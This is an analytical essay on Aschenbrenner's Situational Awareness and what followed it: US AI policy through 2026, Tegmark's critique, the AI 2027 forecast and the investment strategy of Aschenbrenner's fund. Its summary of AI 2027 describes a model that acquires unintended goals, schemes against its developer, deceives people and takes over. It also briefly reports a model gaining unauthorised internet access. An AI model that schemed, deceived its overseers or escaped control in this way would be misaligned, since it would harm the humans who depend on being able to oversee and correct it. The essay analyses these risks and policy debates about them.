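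Tegmark calls the race to AGI a suicide race because both sides lose as soon as either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so it would take over no matter which country built it. If he is right, the value of winning alone in the table above would fall to zero. The character of the winning government, on which Aschenbrenner's case depends, would not matter, because a democracy would gain nothing by finishing ahead of a dictatorship.

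Tegmark proposes that countries instead develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI built for specific purposes, such as finding drugs or driving cars. He thinks it could provide nearly everything people want from AI. Each government would set safety standards, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Regulators expect jet engines to have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, and AGI developers would have to offer a similar numerical guarantee before building it. He thinks the United States and China would adopt such rules out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty, and would then press other countries to follow.

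Readers quickly found weak points in Tegmark's argument. One argued that someone who expects to test a powerful AI safely in a sealed laboratory has no reason to call the race suicidal. Another thought the real dispute was over whether losing control to machines is worse than living under permanent authoritarian rule, since people who mainly fear authoritarian rule will accept some risk of losing control. A third objected to Tegmark's slogan, borrowed from the film *WarGames*, that the only winning move is not to play. One country's decision not to play does not stop the other, so the winning move would have to be an agreement. The two countries would then have to trust each other, at least until both governments share Tegmark's pessimism about control.

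### What the essay could and could not have started

Some of the rivalry is older than the essay. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, about 20 months before Aschenbrenner published. In July 2022, Belfield and Ruhl had complained of "frothier warnings" in Washington about an AI gap with China. Sears, who died in March 2023, had used AI from 2014 onward as a case study. The critic who applied his theory to the essay agrees that governments already saw AI as a route to national supremacy.

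Aschenbrenner could still have changed what the two countries were competing for. Katzke and Futerman distinguish between keeping a general lead in technology, which they call the dominant American view, and racing to build superintelligence. In December 2024 they judged that the idea of a race to superintelligence was gaining influence but had not yet significantly affected military or industrial policy. By October 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, a narrative that the superpowers were already racing had taken hold in the United States. For the idea that the first superintelligence could bring world domination, they cite both Aschenbrenner and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Aschenbrenner popularised the idea and gave it a date, which is a smaller role than inventing it.

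Aschenbrenner's forecast could be right even if his writing greatly influenced the outcome. Suppose the chance of a government AGI project was 40% before he wrote and 45% afterwards. A forecaster who then said 45% would be right, and Aschenbrenner would be responsible for five percentage points of it. Those five points would matter a great deal if his critics are right about how a race would end. The critics cannot refute the forecast by pointing to its effects, but its accuracy would not answer their complaint about his influence. If the project were inevitable, he could not have made it more likely, but he has not shown that it was.

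Aschenbrenner's defenders can also say that if people who expect AGI soon keep quiet, officials will plan later, in a hurry and with less knowledge. One reader of the July 2024 critique argued that Aschenbrenner's claims are mostly about facts, so anyone who thinks them wrong should say why instead of objecting to their tone.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, shows that an author can help plan a project without campaigning for it. She considers a project under direct US government control, takes no position on whether it should exist, and writes that if the scenario is plausible, "it warrants analysis". Under her proposals, technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, a board with legal authority from Congress could refuse permission to train a new model, and a separate team would develop ways to verify treaties. She shares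 Aschenbrenner's fear of dictatorships with powerful AI and considers it essential to stop them from dominating the world, but she wants the project's leaders to remain free to give up the race if they find they cannot run it safely. Her example shows that the argument from silence is a good defence of writing about a government project, but a weaker defence of calling it the only sane option.

### *AI 2027*, a similar forecast with different advice

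If believing that AGI will arrive early is enough to make people call for a race, other forecasters with similar dates should be calling for one too. The best comparison is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario published ten months after Aschenbrenner's essay. Like Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. The scenario opens with Aschenbrenner's phrase, calling it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade.

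Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed to predict accurately. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the others' material into a story.

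In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, uses its models to speed up its own research. China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and steals the weights of an OpenBrain model in February 2027. By September, OpenBrain has an AI that does AI research better than any human. The AI has also learned goals that OpenBrain did not intend, and it is willing to scheme against the company. American officials draw up plans for attacking Chinese data centres. The Chinese government, which is behind, wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

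The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the Americans keep using the suspect model because China is close behind. Its successors deceive them, take over and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the Americans shut the model down, pool the computing power of their leading companies, bring in outside experts and train new models whose reasoning people can read. The United States stays ahead and eventually reaches a settlement with China. This ending has much in common with Aschenbrenner's plan, since in both the government and a single leading company use an American lead to work on safety. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by MIRI, an institute that is very pessimistic about controlling superintelligence, called the race ending the only realistic one and found "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other.

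In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and four co-authors called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the proposal, several companies in several countries would advance slowly and disclose everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work.

| | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* and the 2026 proposal |
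|---|---|---|
| Date | AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" | 2027 the single likeliest year for AGI |
| Controlling superintelligence | Unsolved but solvable | Fails if the race continues |
| Deal with China | Only once the US is clearly winning | A verified slowdown |
| Main advice | Keep the lead through a government project | Delay superintelligence until 2040 |

The date in the title of AI 2027 misled some readers. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could outperform the best human coders was 2030. In July 2025 they had already moved the median in their forecast a year and a half later, while still treating 2027 as a serious possibility. Their forecast is therefore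 further from Aschenbrenner's than the title suggests, though the two remain far closer to each other than to the surveys that put AGI in the 2040s.

*AI 2027* is a counterexample to the claim that short timelines by themselves lead forecasters to call for a race. Its team differs from Aschenbrenner mainly in how hard they think control will be and whether they think China would keep an agreement. Fear of missing out on profits does not clearly distinguish them, since the team also included Jonas Vollmer, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested early in Anthropic, according to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*.

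But two documents are a small sample, and the critics are more worried about what readers do with a forecast than about what it recommends. A short timeline may push officials towards a race even when the author wants a treaty, because treaties take years and a government can fund a project at once. The July 2024 critic partly sympathised with this point but answered that governments drafted and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year, and that a temporary pause could allow time for a longer agreement. *AI 2027* advises against a race but expects short timelines to produce one, since in its scenario American officials decide they have to win once they accept that superintelligence is near.

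Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios, but that doesn't show which lesson he took from it. Kokotajlo was not counting on persuading the government when he presented the 2026 proposal. He told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

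## What Washington did after the essay

Aschenbrenner expected his political predictions to hold whoever won the 2024 election. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the country would need the government to manage superintelligence, and added in brackets "Yes, regardless of the Administration". Five months later voters elected a new administration, which favoured deregulation and commercial deals. Officials have since used language much like his, especially in comparing AI to the Manhattan Project, but by December 2026 they had not started an AGI project.

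A policy has a documented link to the essay if the people behind it name the essay. The link is plausible if the timing and content fit but nobody has confirmed it. The link is absent if the policy has another clear origin or runs against what Aschenbrenner wanted.

### The commission's recommendation

The closest official proposal to The Project came in the *2024 Report to Congress*, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published on 19 November 2024. The commission, a bipartisan body that advises lawmakers on China, urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that was "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It listed this first among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

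They asked Congress for two measures. One was the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The other was to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which makes suppliers fill those orders first. These measures are close to the arrangement Aschenbrenner had in mind when he compared the laboratories to Boeing.

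But the recommendation leaves out most of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a government project. It does not address how to protect model weights, who would command a superintelligence or how to control one. By his reasoning, a programme that paid companies to go faster without securing them would also speed up China.

The commission's definition of AGI was also muddled. It wanted systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that matched an average person at everything would meet the first standard but not the second, so Congress could not have known when the programme had succeeded.

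The commission offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. In the chapter behind the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), it called China's record in AI a "mixed success" and judged that the United States led in models, total computing power and advanced chips. It did show that China wanted to lead the world in AI and was developing it for military use, but a country can do both without trying to build AGI. A journalist who went through the 793-page report found that it mentioned AGI only in the passages recommending the race. The journalist also found references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. One reader replied that such slips had no bearing on whether AGI was close, and that China's private intentions might have changed since the 2017 plan the journalist relied on. They may have, but the commission needed to supply evidence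 of that because it was proposing a crash programme.

Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, has said he proposed the idea to his colleagues. He recalled in an interview with Axios (2025) telling them to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said there were risks to confront along the way, but he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, then an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, promoted the recommendation in public. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the commission's report did not establish this.

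The link to the essay is plausible. The commission's report was current to 11 October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner published, and the chapter drew on a hearing held that February. The analysis does not mention AGI, which suggests that the commission added the idea late, when people in AI and security circles were passing the essay around. However, Kuiken did not mention Aschenbrenner when he explained his reasons to Axios, and said only that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed". The commissioners were also interested in a technology race before the essay appeared. Helberg had given an opening statement at the February hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024).

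### A plan that names the essay

The clearest documented link is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study of how a national project might work. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, call the essay an "influential manifesto". They write that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea reached the mainstream when Aschenbrenner published the essay.

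They interviewed more than 100 specialists, toured data centres with former special forces soldiers and spoke to dozens of congressional offices. They concluded that American data centres depended on Chinese components that could hide surveillance or sabotage, and that replacing those suppliers would take years. They also concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated the laboratories. One researcher told them of a running joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI lab.

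Secure sites and chips take years to build, so work has to start before anyone knows whether superintelligence is coming, but few officials will fund it until they believe superintelligence is coming. Harris and Harris thought the country might have to start building a secure gigawatt-scale data centre within months. They are less confident than Aschenbrenner that a superintelligence can be controlled. They accept that control may be impossible, and want the project to weigh the evidence on this before deciding which capabilities to develop.

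The study is a private proposal, however, and its authors did not get their concern from Aschenbrenner. They had spent 12 months on it by April 2025, so they began about two months before his essay came out. Friends at OpenAI had persuaded them to work on AI and national security as early as 2020, and they had published an earlier report with recommendations for the government in March 2024. They would probably have written something similar without his essay, though perhaps for a smaller audience.

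### Stargate and the Genesis Mission

Days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and two other firms to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. The New Atlantis rounds this to $100 billion a year, about 0.4% of American GDP, the same share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Private investors are paying for Stargate, whereas the government paid for the Manhattan Project. There is no sign of a link between Stargate and the essay, and the press had reported on OpenAI's plans for a $100 billion cluster before Aschenbrenner published.

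The next month the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", one of several examples that Gibbons (2026) collects in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Wright was visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which began as part of the original project. An energy secretary speaking there could easily have made the comparison without Aschenbrenner's essay.

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which also invoked the Manhattan Project. According to Dubach, it mobilised the Energy Department's national laboratories to speed up scientific research with AI. The order could not provide new funding, because only Congress can appropriate money. Under The Project, Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take charge of building superintelligence, whereas the Genesis Mission uses AI in the government's own laboratories and leaves OpenAI,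 Anthropic and Google independent. The order's content shows no link to the essay, though the essay may have influenced its language by helping to make the Manhattan Project a fashionable comparison.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The government came closest to taking control of a laboratory's technology in February 2026. Anthropic already had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, and Dubach reports that its model Claude was the first the government authorised for classified networks. But Anthropic limited how the military could use Claude, and months of negotiation had not resolved the disagreement.

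On Tuesday 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) gave the first account of the meeting. Hegseth demanded unfettered access to Claude and threatened either to cut ties and declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company adapt its model to the military's needs. Fortune (2026) put the deadline at 5:01 p.m. that Friday. It also reported that the designation would force military contractors to drop Anthropic, a treatment normally reserved for firms from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei.

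The Defense Production Act, an early Cold War law, lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The priority rating that the commission had recommended in 2024 rests on the same law, but the commission wanted to get AI companies their equipment sooner, whereas Hegseth threatened to use the law against one of those companies. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that officials spoke of using the software even without Anthropic's agreement (*US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, 2026). Some experts told the Associated Press that this would be unprecedented and could end up in court. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objected that the two threats contradicted each other. One implied that Anthropic was too dangerous for the military to buy from, and the other that it was too important for the military to do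 without.

The dispute supports one part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected officials to refuse to let a chief executive decide how the country used a technology they considered vital to its defence, and Hegseth did refuse. But Hegseth's demand for fewer restrictions on a product would not bring about the custody of model weights, vetted staff and time for safety work that Aschenbrenner wanted. Blacklisting Anthropic would have pushed a leading laboratory out of any national effort. By May 2026, according to Dubach, the government had not invoked the act to set up anything like The Project. The quarrel grew out of a contract, and the first-hand reports do not connect it to the essay.

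It also raises a problem for the "sane chain of command" that Aschenbrenner hoped the government would provide, as it does for nuclear weapons. Gibbons treats nuclear command as a warning. The president alone can order a launch, which makes most Americans uncomfortable, and some members of Congress have tried to limit that power. She sees a similar danger in letting the heads of AI companies decide alone when to release a powerful model. If the president took over that decision on the same terms, it would still rest with one person.

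### Shares in the laboratories

Partial government ownership of AI companies also came up that summer. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case days earlier. By July OpenAI's Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies should each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

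Lichtenberg traces Trump's interest to anger among Trump's supporters about lost jobs and the power of a few technologists. China plays little part in this explanation. A 5% holding would give the public a share of the profits but would not put the government in charge of a training run. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Like Aschenbrenner, he compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and did not want its owners to control it. He said he was concerned about people's jobs, freedom and lives. Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government will take over the laboratories by 2028 could come true for reasons like these instead of the ones he gave.

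### Chips for the Gulf and for China

The administration's policy on chip exports is the best evidence that it did not share the essay's view of the stakes. Aschenbrenner wanted the largest clusters built in the United States. He had asked, expecting the answer no, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" Dubach lists what happened instead:

- In May 2025 the administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries.
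- In November 2025 it authorised 70,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. A branch of Stargate under construction in the Emirates should eventually draw 5 GW.
- In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue.
- In January 2026 a new rule ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for such sales to China. They would judge each application separately.

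These decisions are hard to reconcile with a belief that a lead of a few months could decide a war. A government that believed this would not allow sales of chips, the main input to AI, to its rival in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The Gulf states also got their chips through commercial deals rather than the benefit-sharing Aschenbrenner had proposed.

Late in 2026 policy moved partly back towards restricting China's access to chips. From 19 November companies needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that one of these laboratories, Moonshot, expected the gap between its major releases to double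 to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. The rule serves Aschenbrenner's aim of keeping a lead over China, but the United States had been restricting China's access to chips since 2022, so a link to his essay is plausible at most.

### Attempts to slow down

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw the superintelligence that Aschenbrenner wanted the government to build. The bill has not become law, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

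Two laboratories also paused some of their own work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Aschenbrenner had doubted that competing laboratories would make time for safety without a government project. The pauses show that a company can stop briefly without one, but not that it could stop for long. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

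### Scoring the political predictions

| Prediction | Essay's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People in Washington ask whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Partly met, and early; the commission proposed one in 2024, but there is no consensus |
| Some form of government AGI project exists | 2027–28 | Open; not begun |
| Leading laboratories merge into a national effort | By about 2028 | Open; no merger |
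| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | By about 2028 | Open; nothing near this scale by May 2026 |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | Open; not begun |
| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | No firm date | Not formed; moving the other way |
| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | June 2025 to June 2026 | Impossible to verify from public evidence |

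The main deadlines have not passed, so it is too early to call these predictions failures. Aschenbrenner also expected the government to move slowly at first and then suddenly. The full atomic programme began more than two years after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, and the same interval after the commission's recommendation would end early in 2027.

That pattern makes the forecast hard to test before its deadline, because the forecast is consistent with both action and inaction. The gap between the forecast and events so far still offers some evidence. The largest comparable sum Dubach finds is the roughly $50 billion in the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises semiconductor factories. Congress would have to spend 20 times as much to reach even $1 trillion. The laboratories have not moved toward merging either. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so a merger would now require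 buying out or overruling thousands of new shareholders.

Dubach suggests that several predictions could still come true by 2028, for instance if the Genesis Mission grew into something larger or a different administration tightened export controls. But the next presidential term begins in January 2029, so unless the president changes early, tighter controls by 2028 would require the administration that approved the chip sales to reverse course, probably after a crisis.

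The prediction about leaks may have come true before Aschenbrenner made it. In an investigation that ended in early 2024, anonymous laboratory insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Dubach thinks China caught up mainly by reading published papers and working out American methods for itself, which would mean the essay was right about China's progress but wrong about how it happened.

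### Why influence is hard to establish

Direct testimony from officials is scarce. Goldman writes that policymakers and national security officials eagerly passed the essay around, and that by October 2025 Aschenbrenner was holding private discussions with policymakers, but she names none of them. The best-known political admirer is Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, who praised the essay on social media but held no office. One forum reader guessed that her post might have mattered more than the commission's report, given how much Donald Trump values personal loyalty. *AI 2027*, by contrast, has a named reader in high office, Vice President Vance.

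Without such testimony, the case for influence rests on timing and resemblance, and both have other explanations. The rivalry with China was already shaping policy, and the commission wrote that successive administrations had come to see emerging technologies as central to it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, which would have alarmed Washington even without Aschenbrenner's essay. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" as officials considered tighter export controls. Harris and Harris drew on contacts at OpenAI and other laboratories, where Aschenbrenner had also picked up many of his ideas, so officials could have heard the same argument from several sources.

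The resemblance between Washington's approach and the essay is weak evidence that the essay influenced it. Washington has adopted the talk of a race and the comparison with the Manhattan Project, but both were circulating among specialists before June 2024. Stronger evidence would be policies that follow the essay's more unusual proposals, such as merging the laboratories, moving their researchers to a secure site or offering China a deal from a position of strength, and Washington has adopted none of these. The essay may still have had some influence, since a popular essay can spread a common idea.

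The essay may also have given arguments to people who already favored faster AI development. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had expected national security officials to act on the essay, told Goldman that he worried about how such people would receive it, naming the investor Marc Andreessen and two of Trump's advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Aaronson said that people who thought America must accelerate at all costs would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner did not share that view. The commission's recommendation fits this worry, since it kept the essay's call for a race but left out security and safety. But an official who already wanted to accelerate could have made the same recommendation without reading the essay.

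## The argument for investing on an AGI forecast

*Situational Awareness* had an audience among investors as well as officials. In the first chapter, Aschenbrenner complains that "barely anyone is pricing all this in". An investor who is right about something important before others are can buy the shares that will gain from it and sell them at a higher price once everyone else has noticed. Aschenbrenner's bet against the stock market before Covid had worked in a similar way.

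### Why share prices might be wrong

Many economists doubt that anyone can do this reliably. Under the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect all public information, because people who spot a mistake trade on it until it is gone. In the June 2024 interview, Patel asked why professional analysts had not looked at the same graphs and bought the same shares. Aschenbrenner replied that he used to believe in efficient markets but now thought some groups of smart people, such as those in San Francisco, could see the future better than the rest of society. He cited Covid, which he said a similar group had seen coming and profited from. He did not mention the times such people were wrong, as when many of them trusted Sam Bankman-Fried. The collapse of FTX surprised even the charity where Aschenbrenner worked.

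He made a more testable claim in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, the essay's chapter on the industrial buildup. Analysts seemed to expect Nvidia's 2025 revenue to be about $120–130 billion, and he thought it "pretty obvious" that it would be over $200 billion. Anyone could agree without believing in AGI, because the claim depended only on how many chips technology companies were about to order.

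He told Patel that if AGI were "priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x". He gave no calculation. No giant company could rise that much. Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion in May 2026, according to Dubach, and 100 times that is about five times the world's annual output. Such returns would have to come from smaller companies, options, borrowed money or a series of well-timed trades.

With a payoff that large, investing could be worthwhile even if the forecast were unlikely to come true. A bet that returns 100 times the stake breaks even on average if it succeeds once in 100 tries. An investor therefore only needs AGI to be more likely than prices imply, which is a lower standard than a forecaster has to meet. If prices imply a 5% chance and the true chance is 20%, buying is profitable on average, even though the bet will usually lose.

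### The order of the bets

Aschenbrenner expected to make more than 100 times his money by moving it from one group of companies to the next as AI grew. He explained the idea to Patel by describing an argument he and a friend once had with a colleague, who preferred TSMC to Nvidia because TSMC would profit whoever designed the best AI chip. But AI made up only a couple of percent of TSMC's business. If a company gets 2% of its revenue from AI and that part grows eightfold, its total revenue rises by 14%. If it gets 20% from AI, the same growth raises total revenue by 140%. So he wanted Nvidia first and TSMC later, once AI was a larger part of TSMC's sales.

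Makers of memory and other components came next, followed by power companies. Google would become interesting as its AI revenue approached $100 billion a year. The sequence ended with "the big bond short", a bet that interest rates would rise sharply.

This plan requires holdings that the fund can sell quickly, unlike a venture capital fund's stakes in private startups. When one investor asked Aschenbrenner why he had not started a venture fund, he answered that AGI would affect the economy so much that only "the most liquid markets in the world" would let him profit fully from it (Goldman, 2025, *As AI bubble warnings mount*).

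### From premises to holdings

Most of the fund's known holdings follow from the essay's account of what AI companies would run short of. The essay predicted shortages of advanced packaging, which connects chips to memory, and of the fast memory itself. But it described electricity as probably the biggest constraint. Power companies had committed most of their output in long contracts, and a large nuclear plant takes a decade to build.

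Anyone who already had a large power supply would then own something valuable. In the same chapter he wondered when technology companies would start buying aluminium smelters for their power contracts, and noted that one smelter used 930 megawatts. The fund's investments in bitcoin miners follow the same reasoning. A bitcoin mine already has a large electricity supply, and its owner can replace the mining computers with AI chips. Goldman (2026) reports in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that large miners were already turning their sites over to AI. The fund's largest holding in its February 2026 filing was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity on site, so a data centre using them does not have to wait for a grid connection.

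AI should also make some companies less valuable. *Situational Awareness* predicts that AI workers will replace people in many office jobs. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), investors who disagreed with its title would pay more for whatever AGI needs and less for whatever it replaces, such as a company whose main asset is a well-trained workforce. Fortune (2025) describes the fund as following this strategy, with short positions (bets on falling prices) in industries that could lag behind.

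| What the essay expects | Who gains or loses | Positions in the fund's filings |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for computing keeps multiplying | Makers of chips and memory gain, as do companies that rent out computing | Intel, Broadcom, CoreWeave, storage companies |
| Electricity runs short | Power producers and makers of generating equipment gain | Vistra, Constellation Energy, Bloom Energy |
| Sites with a power supply run short | Bitcoin miners gain | Core Scientific, IREN, Applied Digital, Cipher Mining |
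| AI replaces office workers | Companies that sell office work lose | None visible |
| Economic growth becomes explosive | Owners of long-term bonds lose | None visible |

The last two rows are empty partly because a 13F filing omits shares that a fund has sold short. It does list put options, which gain value when a share price falls. At the end of March 2026, the fund held puts covering $8.46 billion of shares, compared with $5.2 billion of investments that would gain from rising prices, according to Deep Signal's *How Leopold Aschenbrenner Turned an AI Manifesto Into a $13.7 Billion Bet*. The puts themselves cost the fund much less than $8.46 billion.

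The largest of these puts were on Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and a basket of chip companies, all of which supply the AI boom, so the puts were not bets on disruption. According to Deep Signal, the fund bought them because chip shares had become too expensive, even though demand for AI was real. That would fit the essay's claim that power is scarcer than chips. The puts may also have been insurance, since they would pay out if the whole sector fell, including the fund's other holdings.

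### What has to be true for the trade to work

For a fund to profit from an AGI forecast, the forecast has to be right, other investors have to doubt it when the fund buys, and they have to change their minds before the fund has to sell.

Some holdings depend on more of the forecast being right than others. Shares in chip and power companies can do well if technology companies keep spending on AI, whether or not they build AGI. A bet on disruption requires AI that can replace workers, and the bond short requires unprecedented economic growth.

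In 2024 utilities were planning for slow growth in demand, so a power company's shares could be cheap for someone who trusted Aschenbrenner's numbers. Once other investors accept those numbers and bid up the price, the same shares may be a bad investment even if every prediction comes true.

Timing is the hardest part. Patel reminded Aschenbrenner that many people had been right about the internet and still lost money in the dot-com boom because they bought or sold at the wrong time. He also brought up a hedge fund run by the investor Peter Thiel, which people had described as a think tank inside a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner said he wanted to build the same thing, but admitted that Thiel's fund "blew up" and that the case against his own was that it was "too theoretical". His director of research, Carl Shulman, had once worked at Thiel's firm. Aschenbrenner said his fund must be able to survive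 a few wrong calls, such as a year when AI stagnated for lack of data.

Borrowing makes that harder. Suppose a share falls by half and then rises to four times its original price. An investor who used only their own money ends up with four times as much, but one who borrowed half the purchase price has nothing left after the fall. The fund faced this danger in July 2026.

The profits must also still be worth something after AGI arrives. Patel asked whether a brokerage account would mean anything in an economy growing by 50% a year. He pointed out that eighteenth-century landowners did not end up owning the Industrial Revolution. Aschenbrenner expected governments to respect property rights, and said the landowners should have sold their land and invested in the new industries.

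The government takeover he predicted is a further risk to investors, and he told Patel that an investor would have to "get it right on nationalization". If the government took over the laboratories, their shareholders might lose most of the gains. But under the Boeing-like arrangement he expected, the government would still have to pay for chips and electricity, which is a reason to own the suppliers instead of the laboratories.

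### What interest rates would do if investors expected AGI

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to check whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They first made the argument in a forum post, then developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

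People save partly because they expect to need the money later. If they expect to be far richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. The same is true if they expect AI to kill everyone. Either way, there is less money to lend, so interest rates rise. A lender who saw a 50% chance of extinction within a year would want $20 back for every $10, an interest rate of 100%.

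The standard formula relating the real interest rate, *r*, to the growth rate, *g*, is *r* = *ρ* + *σg*. *ρ* measures how much people prefer to have things now rather than later, partly because they might die first, and *σ* measures how strongly they want to keep their consumption steady over time. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which some economists think AI could bring, gives 31%.

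To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues then assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI would cause extinction, and growth of 30% a year if it did not. The table shows how much different forecasts would raise the 30-year real rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
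| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in autumn 2021 the British government had borrowed for 50 years at −2.4%. The essay concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. Rates have hardly moved since it was published. Dubach puts the ten-year real rate at about 2% in mid-2024 and between 2.0% and 2.4% in May 2026, even though AI shares had risen enormously. Bond investors apparently expected AI to become a very large industry but not to cause explosive economic growth.

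Chow and colleagues write that low interest rates could mean either that short timelines are wrong or that investors are wrong, in which case anyone who knows better can make money. They lean towards trusting the market. In one of their examples, shares in lithium producers rose by 461% after the United States announced the first hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium.

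Aschenbrenner knew this argument well. The three economists thank him in their post for his comments, and he cites their work in a footnote to the essay. He accepted the mechanism and chose the second interpretation, that low rates were a sign the market had not priced in AGI. The trade depends on this being true. A reader who trusts markets will count the same rates as evidence against his forecast, and the rates alone are not enough to determine who is right.

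Interest rates are also a weaker test of his main claim than of explosive growth. Investors could expect a model to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 and still think that regulation, construction and slow-moving companies would keep growth far below 30% for decades.

The link between growth and interest rates is uncertain. Chow and colleagues found in data from many countries that real rates rose with expected growth, but growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. Their average estimate of *σ* was about 0.5, half the value in their model. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that growth "is not really one thing". The formula depends on consumption, and an economy could grow for years mostly by building chips and power stations.

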